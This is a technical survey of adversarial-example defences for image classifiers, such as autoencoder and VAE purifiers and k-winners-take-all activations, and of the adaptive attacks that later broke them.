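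Training on clean data does not favour either of these two purifiers. Any purifier of the form (x1 + c·x2, 0) reconstructs every natural input perfectly, whatever the value of c, because x2 is zero for natural inputs. A low reconstruction error on clean pictures is therefore no evidence that c is small. Adding random noise to x2 during training would push c towards zero here. This works less well in thousands of dimensions, because random noise hardly ever points in the few directions an attacker would choose.

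### How a variational autoencoder purifies

An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its codes anywhere, and a code that lies between two familiar ones may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, encodes each picture as a distribution over codes. For each number in the code z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder works from a random draw, z = μ + σ · noise. Training maximises

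E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder gives for the picture x, and p(z), the prior, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. With a common choice of p(x|z), it is the squared distance between x and the decoder's output, multiplied by a negative constant, plus another constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises codes that stray from the prior. For each number in the code it equals

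½ · (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. The whole objective never exceeds log p(x), the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the picture, so researchers call the objective the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The divergence term packs the codes of natural images around zero, and the random draws force neighbouring codes to decode to similar pictures. Most codes near zero should therefore decode to something that looks natural. The simplest VAE purifier uses this in four steps:

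1. The encoder turns the incoming picture, altered or not, into μ and σ.
2. The purifier draws a code from that distribution, or simply uses μ.
3. The decoder turns the code into a new picture.
4. The classifier labels the new picture.

Neither term of the objective involves altered pictures, so training doesn't constrain how the encoder responds to them, just as it didn't constrain c in the example. The attacker can also differentiate through all four steps. If the purifier draws its code at random, the attacker also uses EOT.

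### Five designs and their first results

The early purifiers differ mainly in how they find the replacement picture and in what their developers assumed about the attacker.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used ordinary autoencoders in two ways. Detectors reject a picture if it differs too much from its own reconstruction. Another autoencoder, the reformer, reconstructs each picture that passes and sends the result to the classifier. The detectors should reject pictures far from the surface where clean pictures lie, while pictures close to it should need only a small repair. For MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation pictures. For CIFAR-10, they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for a picture with those for its reconstruction.

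Meng and Chen tested MagNet against ten attacks, assuming that the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. The strongest was the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error rather than keeping the change within a fixed limit. MagNet scored between 92.0% and 100% on MNIST and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. But many of the attacks were weak, and six of the ten on MNIST left the undefended classifier with at least 72% accuracy. They also counted every adversarial example that MagNet rejected as a success for the defence, so the scores are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. This is how MagNet could score 100% against one attack on CIFAR-10 while labelling only 86.8% of clean pictures correctly.

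Meng and Chen reported that attacking the reformer and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero, and they doubted that any defence could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They proposed a "graybox" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its trained weights. To defend against this attacker, they trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random to use. When adversarial examples were made for the autoencoder the system picked, accuracy was about 0%. When they were made for a different one, it was more than 90%. The average was about 81%, roughly what would be expected if the system had a seven in eight chance of picking a different autoencoder from the one attacked. But the attacker had tried to fool only one autoencoder at a time.

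Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the encoder with a search. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator G learns to turn random codes into pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. To purify a picture x, the system looks for the code z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

Defense-GAN starts from R random codes, takes L steps of gradient descent from each, and gives the classifier the generator output G(z) closest to the input. With L = 200 and R = 10, four MNIST classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, a variant with a random first step, and C&W. Samangouei and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system, but argued that backpropagating through 200 steps would be difficult.

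PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and changes each value to the most probable one within a fixed distance. The comparison in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists a reported accuracy of 46% for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

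Defense-VAE purifies an image with a single pass through a VAE trained to reconstruct clean images from their altered versions.

*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses a VAE whose encoder and decoder also take a class label. It reconstructs the input image once for each of the ten labels, then gives the classifier the reconstruction closest to the input. A third term in the training objective rewards reconstructions that a classifier labels correctly.

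PuVAE's main advantage was speed. It purified 128 MNIST images in 0.114 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds, about 130 times as long. When Hwang and colleagues limited both methods to one second, PuVAE kept 81% to 92% accuracy under four attacks, compared with 69% to 74% for Defense-GAN. On CIFAR-10, PuVAE kept only 32% to 36% accuracy, with the perturbation budget set to 0.06 for attacks that have one.

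All these attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the figures apply only to an attacker who does not know about PuVAE. Choosing the closest of ten reconstructions is a form of classification, and an attacker who knew the system could try to move the picture closer to the reconstruction for a wrong label. PuVAE's speed would also help this attacker, since each attack step needs only one quick pass through the purifier.

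### What stronger attacks left

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet under its own graybox conditions. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would fool the classifier whichever reformer was used, and would also pass every detector. They made their detectors ten times as strict as MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean pictures, so that the altered pictures would also get past detectors not used in the search. They then attacked a MagNet built from 16 other autoencoders.

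The attack produced a wrong label chosen in advance for 99% of pictures on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. With MagNet, the average l2 size of the change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Like the purifier in the two-dimensional example, MagNet made the attacker's change somewhat larger but did not prevent the attack. Choosing among autoencoders at random gave little protection because an example that fools 32 of them usually fools another one too.

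An attacker can be fairly successful against MagNet without knowing about it. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet is less effective against the EAD attack, which favours changes with a small l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all values).

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a purifier that Shen and colleagues had trained as part of a GAN to turn adversarial examples back into clean pictures. Their C&W attack, applied to the purifier and classifier together, succeeded every time. The adversarial examples were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the purified versions were 5.8 away, so the purifier had made the change larger. The same thing happened in the last row of the two-dimensional example, where a change of 0.2 became one of 1.2. In some pictures, the purifier darkened faint lines that the attack had added.

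Defense-GAN's first results contained a warning sign of masked gradients, because an attacker with less knowledge did better. One of its MNIST classifiers kept 98.8% accuracy when the attacker applied the fast gradient sign method with full knowledge of the system. It kept only 93.1% and 91.4% when an attacker without access to the system's weights computed the same attack on two substitute networks. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern.

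Samangouei and colleagues also found that white-box accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.8% when they lengthened the search from 25 steps to 200, and interpreted this as greater robustness. But a longer search also makes the gradient harder to compute, which would produce the same rise. Accuracy against attacks from a substitute network, which do not depend on that gradient, began to fall once the search became too long.

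Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) tested Defense-GAN with BPDA in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, treating the defence's search as if it returned its input unchanged. They trained their own GAN, kept the original values of L and R, and used 1,000 MNIST digits.

| Attack on Defense-GAN | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 92.2% |
| One gradient-sign step, budget 0.3 | 87.8% |
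| PGD, 40 steps, budget 0.3 | 44.0% |
| C&W, l2 norm | 36.5% |

Judged by the single step alone, the defence would still look strong. The remaining 36.5% is an upper bound, and an attack that searches the generator's codes directly might lower it further.

PixelDefend lost more accuracy under an adaptive attack, dropping from the reported 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues give both figures in their comparison and take the lower one from Athalye and colleagues.

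*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* (2019) used a VAE as the classifier. For each label, the system encodes the picture, draws ten codes, and decodes each one into a picture and a label. It adds up four terms: the error in the rebuilt picture, the error in the label, and the log probabilities of the code under the prior and under the encoder's distribution. It picks the label with the best score, unless a detector rejects the picture because its class probabilities look unusual.

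Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes after a few standard tests, such as running PGD for more steps, were ineffective. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per picture, mainly because the system's scores depended heavily on its random draws, rather than because of the changes. The system misclassified an unaltered test picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it made a mistake. Drawing more codes would fix this, but would make each classification slower.

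To find adversarial examples that did not depend on luck, they compared the four terms and found that only the label error varied much between classes. They then ran PGD on that term alone, with 100 codes per step instead of ten. This attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

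The CIFAR-10 version took its input from an inner layer of an ordinary image classifier rather than from pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures to imitate that layer's output for a picture of another class, they fooled the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked in about 90% of runs, and the attack reached 100% once they held the random draws constant. So the part of the system that judged how well each label explained the picture hardly affected the result.

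In *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026) placed a detector in front of a VAE purifier. The detector measures distances between codes and rejects inputs that look abnormal, which should catch attacks that the VAE cannot repair. Against white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, the combination had a "defense success rate" of 30.28%. Defense-VAE's rate was about 30 percentage points lower, so it stopped almost none of the attacks.

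The 30.28% figure comes from the new defence's own developers, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet shows that an attacker can both satisfy a detector and fool a purifier. It is also easier to raise the success rate of a system that can reject its input than to raise robust accuracy. The Defense-VAE result is more convincing because it comes from an attack that succeeded.

### Adjusting the input instead of rebuilding it

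Yang and colleagues' own method instead keeps the original picture and uses the VAE to find a small correction to it. They trained an encoder, a decoder and a classifier together, with the encoder's code as the classifier's input. At test time, the purifier adjusts the pixels in 32 signed gradient steps to raise the ELBO, keeping the total correction within 8/255 per value. It does this from 16 random starting points and keeps the result with the best score. This is PGD used to make the picture more natural according to the VAE.

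In the two-dimensional example, this method would succeed where the simple purifier failed. The faulty encoder reconstructs the altered input badly enough to expose the attack, because the distance between an input and its reconstruction is √37 · |x2|, or about 6.1 times the size of x2. If the purifier starts at (1, 0.2) and changes the input to reduce that distance, it moves x2 back to 0, leaves x1 unchanged and recovers (1, 0).

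Yang and colleagues give conditions under which this works in general. Suppose a person would give x the same label after any change of size up to τ, and the VAE rebuilds x with an error of κ. Let the attacker's change and the purifier's correction each be no larger than (τ − κ)/2. If the purified picture also has a reconstruction error of at most κ, its reconstruction can be no further from x than

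(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

A person would therefore give that reconstruction the correct label. The system will too if its classifier always labels a code as a person would label the picture decoded from it, a property Yang and colleagues call semantic consistency. The guarantee depends on this property, but nobody can verify it for every code of a trained network. Training the classifier and decoder on the same codes encourages semantic consistency but does not ensure it.

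On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the reconstruction seemed to agree with the classifier's answer. When an attack made the classifier answer "2", the reconstruction often looked like a 2 as well. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions of attacked pictures were merely blurry, so the purifier had less to correct.

Each row of the following table gives Yang and colleagues' results at an l∞ budget of 8/255. None of these models had adversarial training.

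| Model and data | Clean, before purification | Clean, after | After purification, under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.82% | 85.12% | 57.15% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 91.82% | 77.97% | 47.43% |
| Small network, SVHN | 95.27% | 86.29% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 72.37% | 42.96% | 16.87% |

Replacing the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder in the small CIFAR-10 network cut accuracy under BPDA from 43.02% to 0.70%. Both versions purified inputs by lowering the reconstruction error.

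If the 57.15% figure is right, this purifier is more robust than the 2017 adversarially trained network, which kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the BPDA attack took only 50 steps and computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Differentiating through the 32 purification steps, averaging over the random starting points, or doing both might lower the figure. Yang and colleagues tried an attack that also raises the ELBO, to leave the purifier less to correct, but it made little difference to the defence. Their comparison includes a purifier by Shi and colleagues that adjusts the input at test time, guided by a self-supervised task. Its accuracy was 53.58% under standard attacks but 3.70% when Croce and colleagues adapted the attack to it.

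Purification is also slow. It takes 17.65 seconds for 256 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, on the order of 100 times as long as ordinary classification.

### How much the code should hold

Shortening a purifier's code helps remove the attacker's change, but it also removes detail from the picture. Li and colleagues point out that on harder datasets a narrow bottleneck, the layer that holds the code, blurs the output and makes the classifier lose much of its accuracy on clean images. The blur therefore also limits how well the defence can work under attack.

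PuVAE and MagNet handle this trade-off differently. PuVAE's code has only 32 numbers, which is plenty for a digit but few for a photograph, and this may explain much of its poor accuracy on CIFAR-10. MagNet lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The drop on CIFAR-10 was that small because the autoencoder had hardly any bottleneck. None of its layers reduced the size of the picture, and Meng and Chen relied on training with added noise to stop it from copying its input.

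Defense-GAN can trade robustness for accuracy on clean images without retraining, by changing the number of search steps. More steps bring the generator's output G(z) closer to the input, which improves clean accuracy. With too many steps, the generator also starts to reproduce the attacker's change, which is why accuracy fell under attacks built on a substitute network.

In a VAE, the weights on the reconstruction and divergence terms matter as well as the length of the code. When Hwang and colleagues gave reconstruction a high weight in PuVAE, the encoder used improbable codes for some inputs and the decoder produced strange pictures. When they gave the divergence a high weight, PuVAE produced a typical example of whichever class it was given, even if the input belonged to another class. They chose weights of 0.01 for reconstruction, 0.1 for the divergence and 10 for correct classification,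 which gave the best accuracy under attack. The output of such a purifier is close to a standard picture of a class, so the defence depends almost entirely on choosing the right class.

Even the shortest possible code does not make the purifier safe. In the two-dimensional example, the code is a single number and the purifier reproduces clean inputs exactly, but the attack still works because that number depends on x2. A bottleneck can guarantee that the output resembles natural data, but not that it resembles the picture the attacker started from.

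### Training the purifier against attacks

Training on altered pictures is one way to control how the encoder responds to them. Li and colleagues froze an ordinary classifier, placed an autoencoder in front of it, and adversarially trained only the autoencoder. At each training step they ran PGD against the whole system and adjusted the autoencoder to lower the resulting loss. For CIFAR-10 they avoided the blur by adding connections that carry fine detail around the bottleneck. The code then no longer limits what gets through, so the network has to learn what to remove during training.

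On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 for PGD, their white-box tests gave these results:

| System | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with adversarial training | 99.1% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| HGD, an earlier denoiser | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Classifier with adversarial training | 99.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

HGD's training also included adversarial examples, but its developers did not keep making new ones against the denoiser as it learned. It removed the attacks used in its training but failed against one aimed at the denoiser. Defense-VAE, which trains on pairs of altered and clean inputs, has the same weakness unless someone keeps making new adversarial examples against the VAE during training. The adversarially trained autoencoder did far better, though still worse than an adversarially trained classifier. Its advantage is that a developer can train it once and place it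 in front of other classifiers.

Among VAE purifiers without adversarial training, Defense-VAE failed when other researchers attacked it with full knowledge of the defence, and PuVAE's published results come from attacks that ignored the purifier. CARSO pairs a VAE purifier with an adversarially trained classifier, so its results don't measure what a VAE achieves alone. Yang and colleagues' method is the best remaining candidate, but its 57.15% result comes from attacks run by its own developers. No purifier of this kind therefore appears to have withstood a strong adaptive attack run by independent researchers, and neither had MagNet or PixelDefend when they were published.

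## Keeping only the strongest activations: k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all activation, or k-WTA, changes the classifier itself, whereas a purifier changes the picture before the classifier receives it. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed k-WTA in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* as a replacement for the function that most image classifiers apply after each layer. They cited work suggesting that accurate classifiers always have adversarial examples, so they tried to make the examples hard to find instead of removing them. This is deliberate gradient masking, and it protects a network only until someone finds a better way to search for adversarial examples.

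### The activation function

Each layer of a network computes a list of N values, y₁ to y_N. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero and passes the rest on. k-WTA instead ranks all the values in the layer:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

Whether k-WTA keeps a value depends on every other value in the layer, whereas ReLU considers only the value's own sign. k-WTA passes the winning values through unchanged, even if they are negative.

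Layers differ in size, so the same k would keep a larger fraction of the values in a small layer than in a large one. Xiao and colleagues therefore fix the sparsity ratio γ, the fraction of values to keep, and set k to γ · N, rounded down, where N is the number of values in the layer. They tried giving different layers different ratios but found no clear benefit.

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of C channels, each a grid of H × W values. Xiao and colleagues got better results by choosing the k largest values from the whole stack than by choosing them separately in each channel. For example, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 outputs, and γ = 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them. The share kept may vary by channel, from none of the values to most of them. Finding the k-th largest value takes time proportional to the number of values, as ReLU does, so replacing ReLU with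 k-winners-take-all adds little computation.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng implement k-winners-take-all in a few lines on the page that accompanies their code, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All*. The implementation finds the k-th largest value, builds a mask with a 1 for every value at least that large (the winners) and a 0 for the others, and multiplies the layer's output by the mask. Backpropagation treats the mask as a constant, so the gradient shows how the network responds to changes in the winners while the same values keep winning. It doesn't show how close a losing value is to becoming a winner.

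Networks with γ at or below about 0.2 train slowly, because fewer active values make the network less expressive and different pictures activate different parts of it. Xiao and colleagues still prefer small ratios, which they expect to resist attacks better, so they lower γ gradually during training. For γ = 0.1 without adversarial training, they trained at γ = 0.2 for 50 passes through the data, then lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes for another 40 passes. They use this procedure only for ratios below 0.2, where it improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under their attacks.

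### How a tiny change makes the output jump

Suppose a layer has three activations, (2.00, 1.01, 1.00), and k = 2. The next layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 3, −3) and adds up the results. k-WTA keeps the first two activations, so the output is

2.00 × 1 + 1.01 × 3 = 5.03

Now let a tiny change in the picture swap the last two activations, giving (2.00, 1.00, 1.01). k-WTA keeps the first and third, and the output becomes

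2.00 × 1 + 1.01 × (−3) = −1.03

Neither activation moved by more than 0.01, but the output fell by 6.06. With ReLU, all three activations would have contributed to the output, which would have fallen from 2.03 to 1.97.

The gradient before the swap is misleading. It is (1, 3, 0) with respect to the three activations, so the third appears to have no effect. According to this gradient, an attacker changing only the second activation would have to lower it by about 1.68 to push the output below zero, but raising the third by 0.02 is enough.

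Xiao and colleagues give the size of the jump in general. When value j replaces value i among the winners, the two are equal for an instant. If x* is their common value and wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights they meet in the next layer, the jump is

(wⱼ − wᵢ) · x*

If the two activations in the example meet at 1.005, the jump is −6 × 1.005, or −6.03. The swap always happens at the k-th largest value, which is higher when k is smaller. With k = 1 and a largest activation of 2, the same difference in weights would produce a jump of about 12. This is why Xiao and colleagues expected a smaller γ to make attacks harder.

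The jumps that make adversarial examples hard to find with gradients can also create new ones. If the sign of the output decided the label in this example, the tiny change would have altered the label under k-winners-take-all but not under ReLU.

### Why the network can still learn

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, a k-WTA network is a linear function of its input. When any winner changes, the network switches to another linear function and its output jumps. ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces, but their output doesn't jump where the pieces meet.

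Xiao and colleagues' first theorem concerns how close together the edges are in the space of inputs. It covers a single layer of width l with random weights and no bias terms, applied to an input x with m values. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies all the layer's outputs by that number and leaves their ranking alone, so the theorem ignores changes of this kind. It measures only the part of a change that is perpendicular to x. Let β be the square of that part's length divided by the square of the length of x. The theorem requires a width of at least

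l ≥ C · (m / (γβ)) · log(m / (γβ))

where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With high probability, every input whose perpendicular distance from x is at least as large as β specifies then has a different set of winners. Ignoring the logarithm, a layer four times as wide halves the distance at which the theorem guarantees a change. Wide layers therefore have dense jumps, and an attacker who takes even a short step will probably cross some.

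The theorem describes a trend but doesn't give a usable distance for a real network. A CIFAR-10 picture has m = 3,072 values. With γ = 0.1 and β close to 1, which means a perpendicular change about as long as the picture, the formula requires about 317,000 × C outputs. The layer with 65,536 outputs is too small unless C is below about 0.2, and the proof needs C to be large. Xiao and colleagues' plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 pictures are better evidence for dense jumps in trained networks. The plots are smooth for ReLU networks and full of spikes for k-WTA networks.

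A smaller γ makes each jump larger, but the formula then requires a wider layer for the same density of jumps, which suggests that a layer of fixed width has fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues use these opposing effects to explain their measurements. As they lowered γ from 0.2 to about 0.1, accuracy under PGD rose and clean accuracy hardly changed. Below about 0.1, both fell sharply.

The second theorem addresses why the jumps don't ruin training, which also follows gradients, but with respect to the weights instead of the input. For any fixed collection of pictures that are not just brighter or darker copies of one another, if a layer with random weights is wide enough, then with high probability no two pictures will share a winner. Each picture then depends on weights that no other picture uses. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the next layer can then fit any labels, since it can set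 a weight for one winner of each picture without changing the output for the others.

Xiao and colleagues used ratios too high for every picture to have its own separate set of winners. If each picture activates a tenth of the layer, at most ten pictures can have sets that don't overlap, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Their theorem avoids this limit by holding k fixed as the layer grows, so the ratio γ shrinks towards zero. They acknowledge that in practice the sets overlap but are only weakly correlated.

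They infer from the theorem that jumps are sparse in the space of weights. A small weight update should change the winners for only a few pictures, which hardly affects a training loss summed over many. They also point out that a network has far more weights than an input has values. The argument is plausible but unproven, though in their plot the loss of a k-WTA ResNet-18 changed almost smoothly with the weights during training. The network trains because the developer follows a gradient averaged over many pictures, while the attacker follows the gradient for one.

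### The original tests

Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences with missing gradients, but they gave two reasons to expect it to fail against k-WTA. First, they knew of no smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network. Second, even if an attacker found one for a single activation function, they would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up until the estimated gradient was useless. Xiao and colleagues also distinguished k-WTA from defences that hide an existing gradient, because the gradient of a k-WTA network is undefined at a jump.

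However, PGD almost never lands exactly on a jump, so the program nearly always returns an accurate gradient. That gradient holds only up to the next jump.

The following table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 and an l∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The momentum attack is a version of PGD that keeps part of its previous direction at each step. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the picture towards the nearest decision boundary. In the last row, the attacker made the adversarial examples on a different network, VGG19.

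| Attack | ReLU | k-WTA | ReLU with adversarial training | k-WTA with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 13.3% | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| Momentum attack, 20 steps | 0.0% | 13.1% | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 27.9% | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 1.5% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 70.4% |
| Transfer from VGG19 | 18.9% | 62.6% | 71.0% | 73.4% |

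Under the most effective attack in each column, k-WTA raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. It also raised accuracy in two larger architectures and with two other forms of adversarial training. The highest CIFAR-10 result was 55.0%, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a loss term to balance clean accuracy against robustness. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a k-WTA network without adversarial training kept 62.2% accuracy against 20-step PGD, while its ReLU counterpart fell to 0%.

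Xiao and colleagues also checked whether any black-box attack beat the gradient attacks, which would be a sign of masked gradients. None did, even when the attacker made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network. On these examples, the k-WTA network was 71.2% accurate without adversarial training and 67.2% with it, well above its accuracy under PGD.

This check was worthwhile, but Xiao and colleagues ran it with transfer attacks, a weak kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues explain that two networks with the same design can represent pictures quite differently after separate training, so an example that fools one often fails on the other. By their estimate, the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%. Xiao and colleagues mentioned attacks that query the target directly,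 but judged them less effective than attacks that follow its gradients.

That judgement does not hold when gradients are masked. For example, Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding an undefended network's final scores to a very fine grid makes PGD fail, but an attacker can still estimate the gradient by comparing scores at nearby points.

They list other weaknesses in the original tests. Xiao and colleagues did not plot accuracy against the size of the budget. Their gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts, although restarts often lower accuracy by a further 10% or more. They also used C&W and DeepFool, which minimise the l2 length of the change, but measured accuracy under an l∞ budget. These two attacks should leave accuracy much higher than attacks designed for l∞, but the results were often within a few percentage points of each other.

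### Why more steps of PGD did not help

Tramèr and colleagues tested the released ResNet-18 models with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. They began with ordinary PGD and raised the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss fluctuated strongly throughout, and the attack made no reliable progress. When it found an adversarial example, it seemed to do so by chance.

To see why, they plotted the gap between the true label's score and the next highest score as they moved a picture in a random direction. The line is nearly flat for a short distance, jumps to a different level, stays there, and jumps again. The plot covers changes of at most 0.1%.

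The budget of 8/255 is about 3.1% of the pixel range, some thirty times the width of the plot. Xiao and colleagues ran PGD with steps of 0.003, or 0.3% of the range, so a single step was three times as long as the plotted line. Each step would follow the slope of one flat stretch, cross many jumps, and land on another stretch whose level had little to do with that slope. Taking more steps would only repeat this, and much shorter steps would not solve the problem either, because the slope of a stretch doesn't show what happens at its edge.

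In the original paper, a ReLU network correctly classified 75.5% of PGD examples made on a k-WTA network, but only 4.8% of those made on another ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues suggested that k-WTA and ReLU networks have largely separate adversarial examples. PGD may instead have fooled the k-WTA network by happening to cross a jump that other networks don't have in the same place.

### The attack that averages over a neighbourhood

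Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attacker should ignore the individual jumps and estimate how the loss changes over a larger area. At every step, their attack used 20,000 random perturbations of the current picture, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. It combined the results into one direction and moved the picture accordingly. After 100 steps, almost no correct predictions were left:

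| CIFAR-10 network | Claimed robust accuracy | After the averaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The claimed figures are the ones Tramèr and colleagues cite. The original paper's table gives 50.7% for the second network, but the difference hardly matters here.

Averaging works because it smooths the loss. Let L(x) be the loss at x, and let L̄(x) be its average over all the perturbed copies x + δ, where δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ. As long as L is bounded, L̄ has a gradient everywhere, however jagged L is. When x moves slightly, the copies cover almost the same area as before, and a single jump in L affects only the few copies that cross it. Random jumps up and down mostly cancel, while any trend across the neighbourhood remains. Such a trend is likely, because a network that classifies 89.3% of new pictures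 correctly must respond to more than the position of its jumps.

Training works for much the same reason, except that the developer averages over different pictures, while an attacker can average over as many noisy copies of a single picture as needed.

The argument about BPDA also doesn't apply to this attack, because it smooths the loss of the whole network from outside. It needs no substitute for any individual layer, so no errors build up from layer to layer. Even if Xiao and colleagues were right that BPDA would fail, that would rule out only one kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues leave finding a smooth approximation of k-WTA as an exercise. Another exercise they suggest is to make adversarial examples on a network with a larger γ and transfer them to the sparser one, as in an earlier attack on random pruning.

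### Averaged gradients or finite differences

There is some doubt about what exactly the attack averaged. The formula in the paper adds up gradients at pairs of points on opposite sides of the picture:

g(x) = (2 / (σM)) · Σ [ ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ) ]

with M = 20,000 and the sum running over M/2 draws of δ. But the surrounding text proposes a "strong black-box attack" that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences, meaning differences in the loss between separate points. The usual formula for that, with n pairs, is

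g(x) = (1 / (2nσ²)) · Σ δ · [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ]

For a smooth loss, both formulas estimate the gradient of L̄, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect PGD. For a loss with jumps, they can give completely different results. Suppose the loss has a slope of −10 between jumps but jumps up by 0.03 after each 0.001. Over a distance of 0.001 it falls by 0.01 and rises by 0.03, so the overall slope is +20. Backpropagation always returns a gradient of −10, so even averaging 20,000 gradients gives −10, and the attacker moves in the wrong direction. Comparing the loss at x + 0.03 with the loss at x − 0.03 gives a difference of 1.2 over a distance of 0.06, which is the correct slope of +20.

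Averaging gradients can still work if the slopes between jumps differ from the overall trend mainly by noise. Finite differences don't depend on this, because they include the jumps.

Most of the evidence points to finite differences. Tramèr and colleagues describe them in their text and call the attack black-box in one of their exercises. Dividing by σ also makes sense for finite differences but not for an average of gradients. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, describes the 2020 attack as querying the model and using finite differences. But this account is second-hand and the printed formula contradicts it, so the question is not settled. Anyone repeating the test should run both versions and report the lower accuracy.

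The number of samples is easier to explain if the attack did use finite differences. Each pair of points measures the slope in only one random direction, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions. With n pairs, the typical error of the estimate is about √(3,072 / n) times the length of the true gradient, even if the loss is perfectly linear. That is 5.5 times the length with 100 pairs, and about 0.55 times with the 10,000 pairs from 20,000 points, so the larger sample gives an estimate that points in roughly the right direction. Jumps in the loss add more noise. Over 100 steps, the attack evaluates the network two million times for each picture, compared with 400 times for the longer PGD run. A tester with the weights can run that many evaluations, but an attacker who pays for every query may not be able to afford them.

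### Why it made adversarial training worse

Replacing ReLU with k-WTA removed nearly all of the accuracy that adversarial training preserves under attack, leaving 0.16%. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, the adversarially trained ReLU network of the same design kept 43.6% accuracy under the most effective attack. Later tests of similar networks suggest that a stronger attack would lower that figure only somewhat.

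Adversarial training depends on a strong training attack. Xiao and colleagues used PGD with eight steps, which is usually enough to raise the loss a great deal on a ReLU network. On a k-WTA network, even 400 steps made no steady progress, so the training examples must have been far from the worst ones available. The network learned to classify images that PGD had changed more or less at random, and its training included few of the changes that a better attack finds. Athalye and colleagues had already seen another defence weaken adversarial training.

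Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the first PGD run that the jumps could also cause errors where an ordinary network would be confidently right, as in the example where the output went from 5.03 to −1.03. Their results don't separate this effect from that of poor training examples. A developer could test the effect of poor training examples by training with the averaging attack, but with 20,000 samples per step this would be extremely slow.

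### Later tests and the developers' response

AutoAttack would have revealed much of the problem, but it did not exist when Xiao and colleagues ran their tests. The k-WTA network that fell to 18.50% in Croce and Hein's tests has a reported accuracy of 52.4%, the same as Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained DenseNet-121, a network with more connections between layers. Restarting Square Attack lowered the accuracy further, so a developer who relied on a single AutoAttack run would still have overstated the network's robustness.

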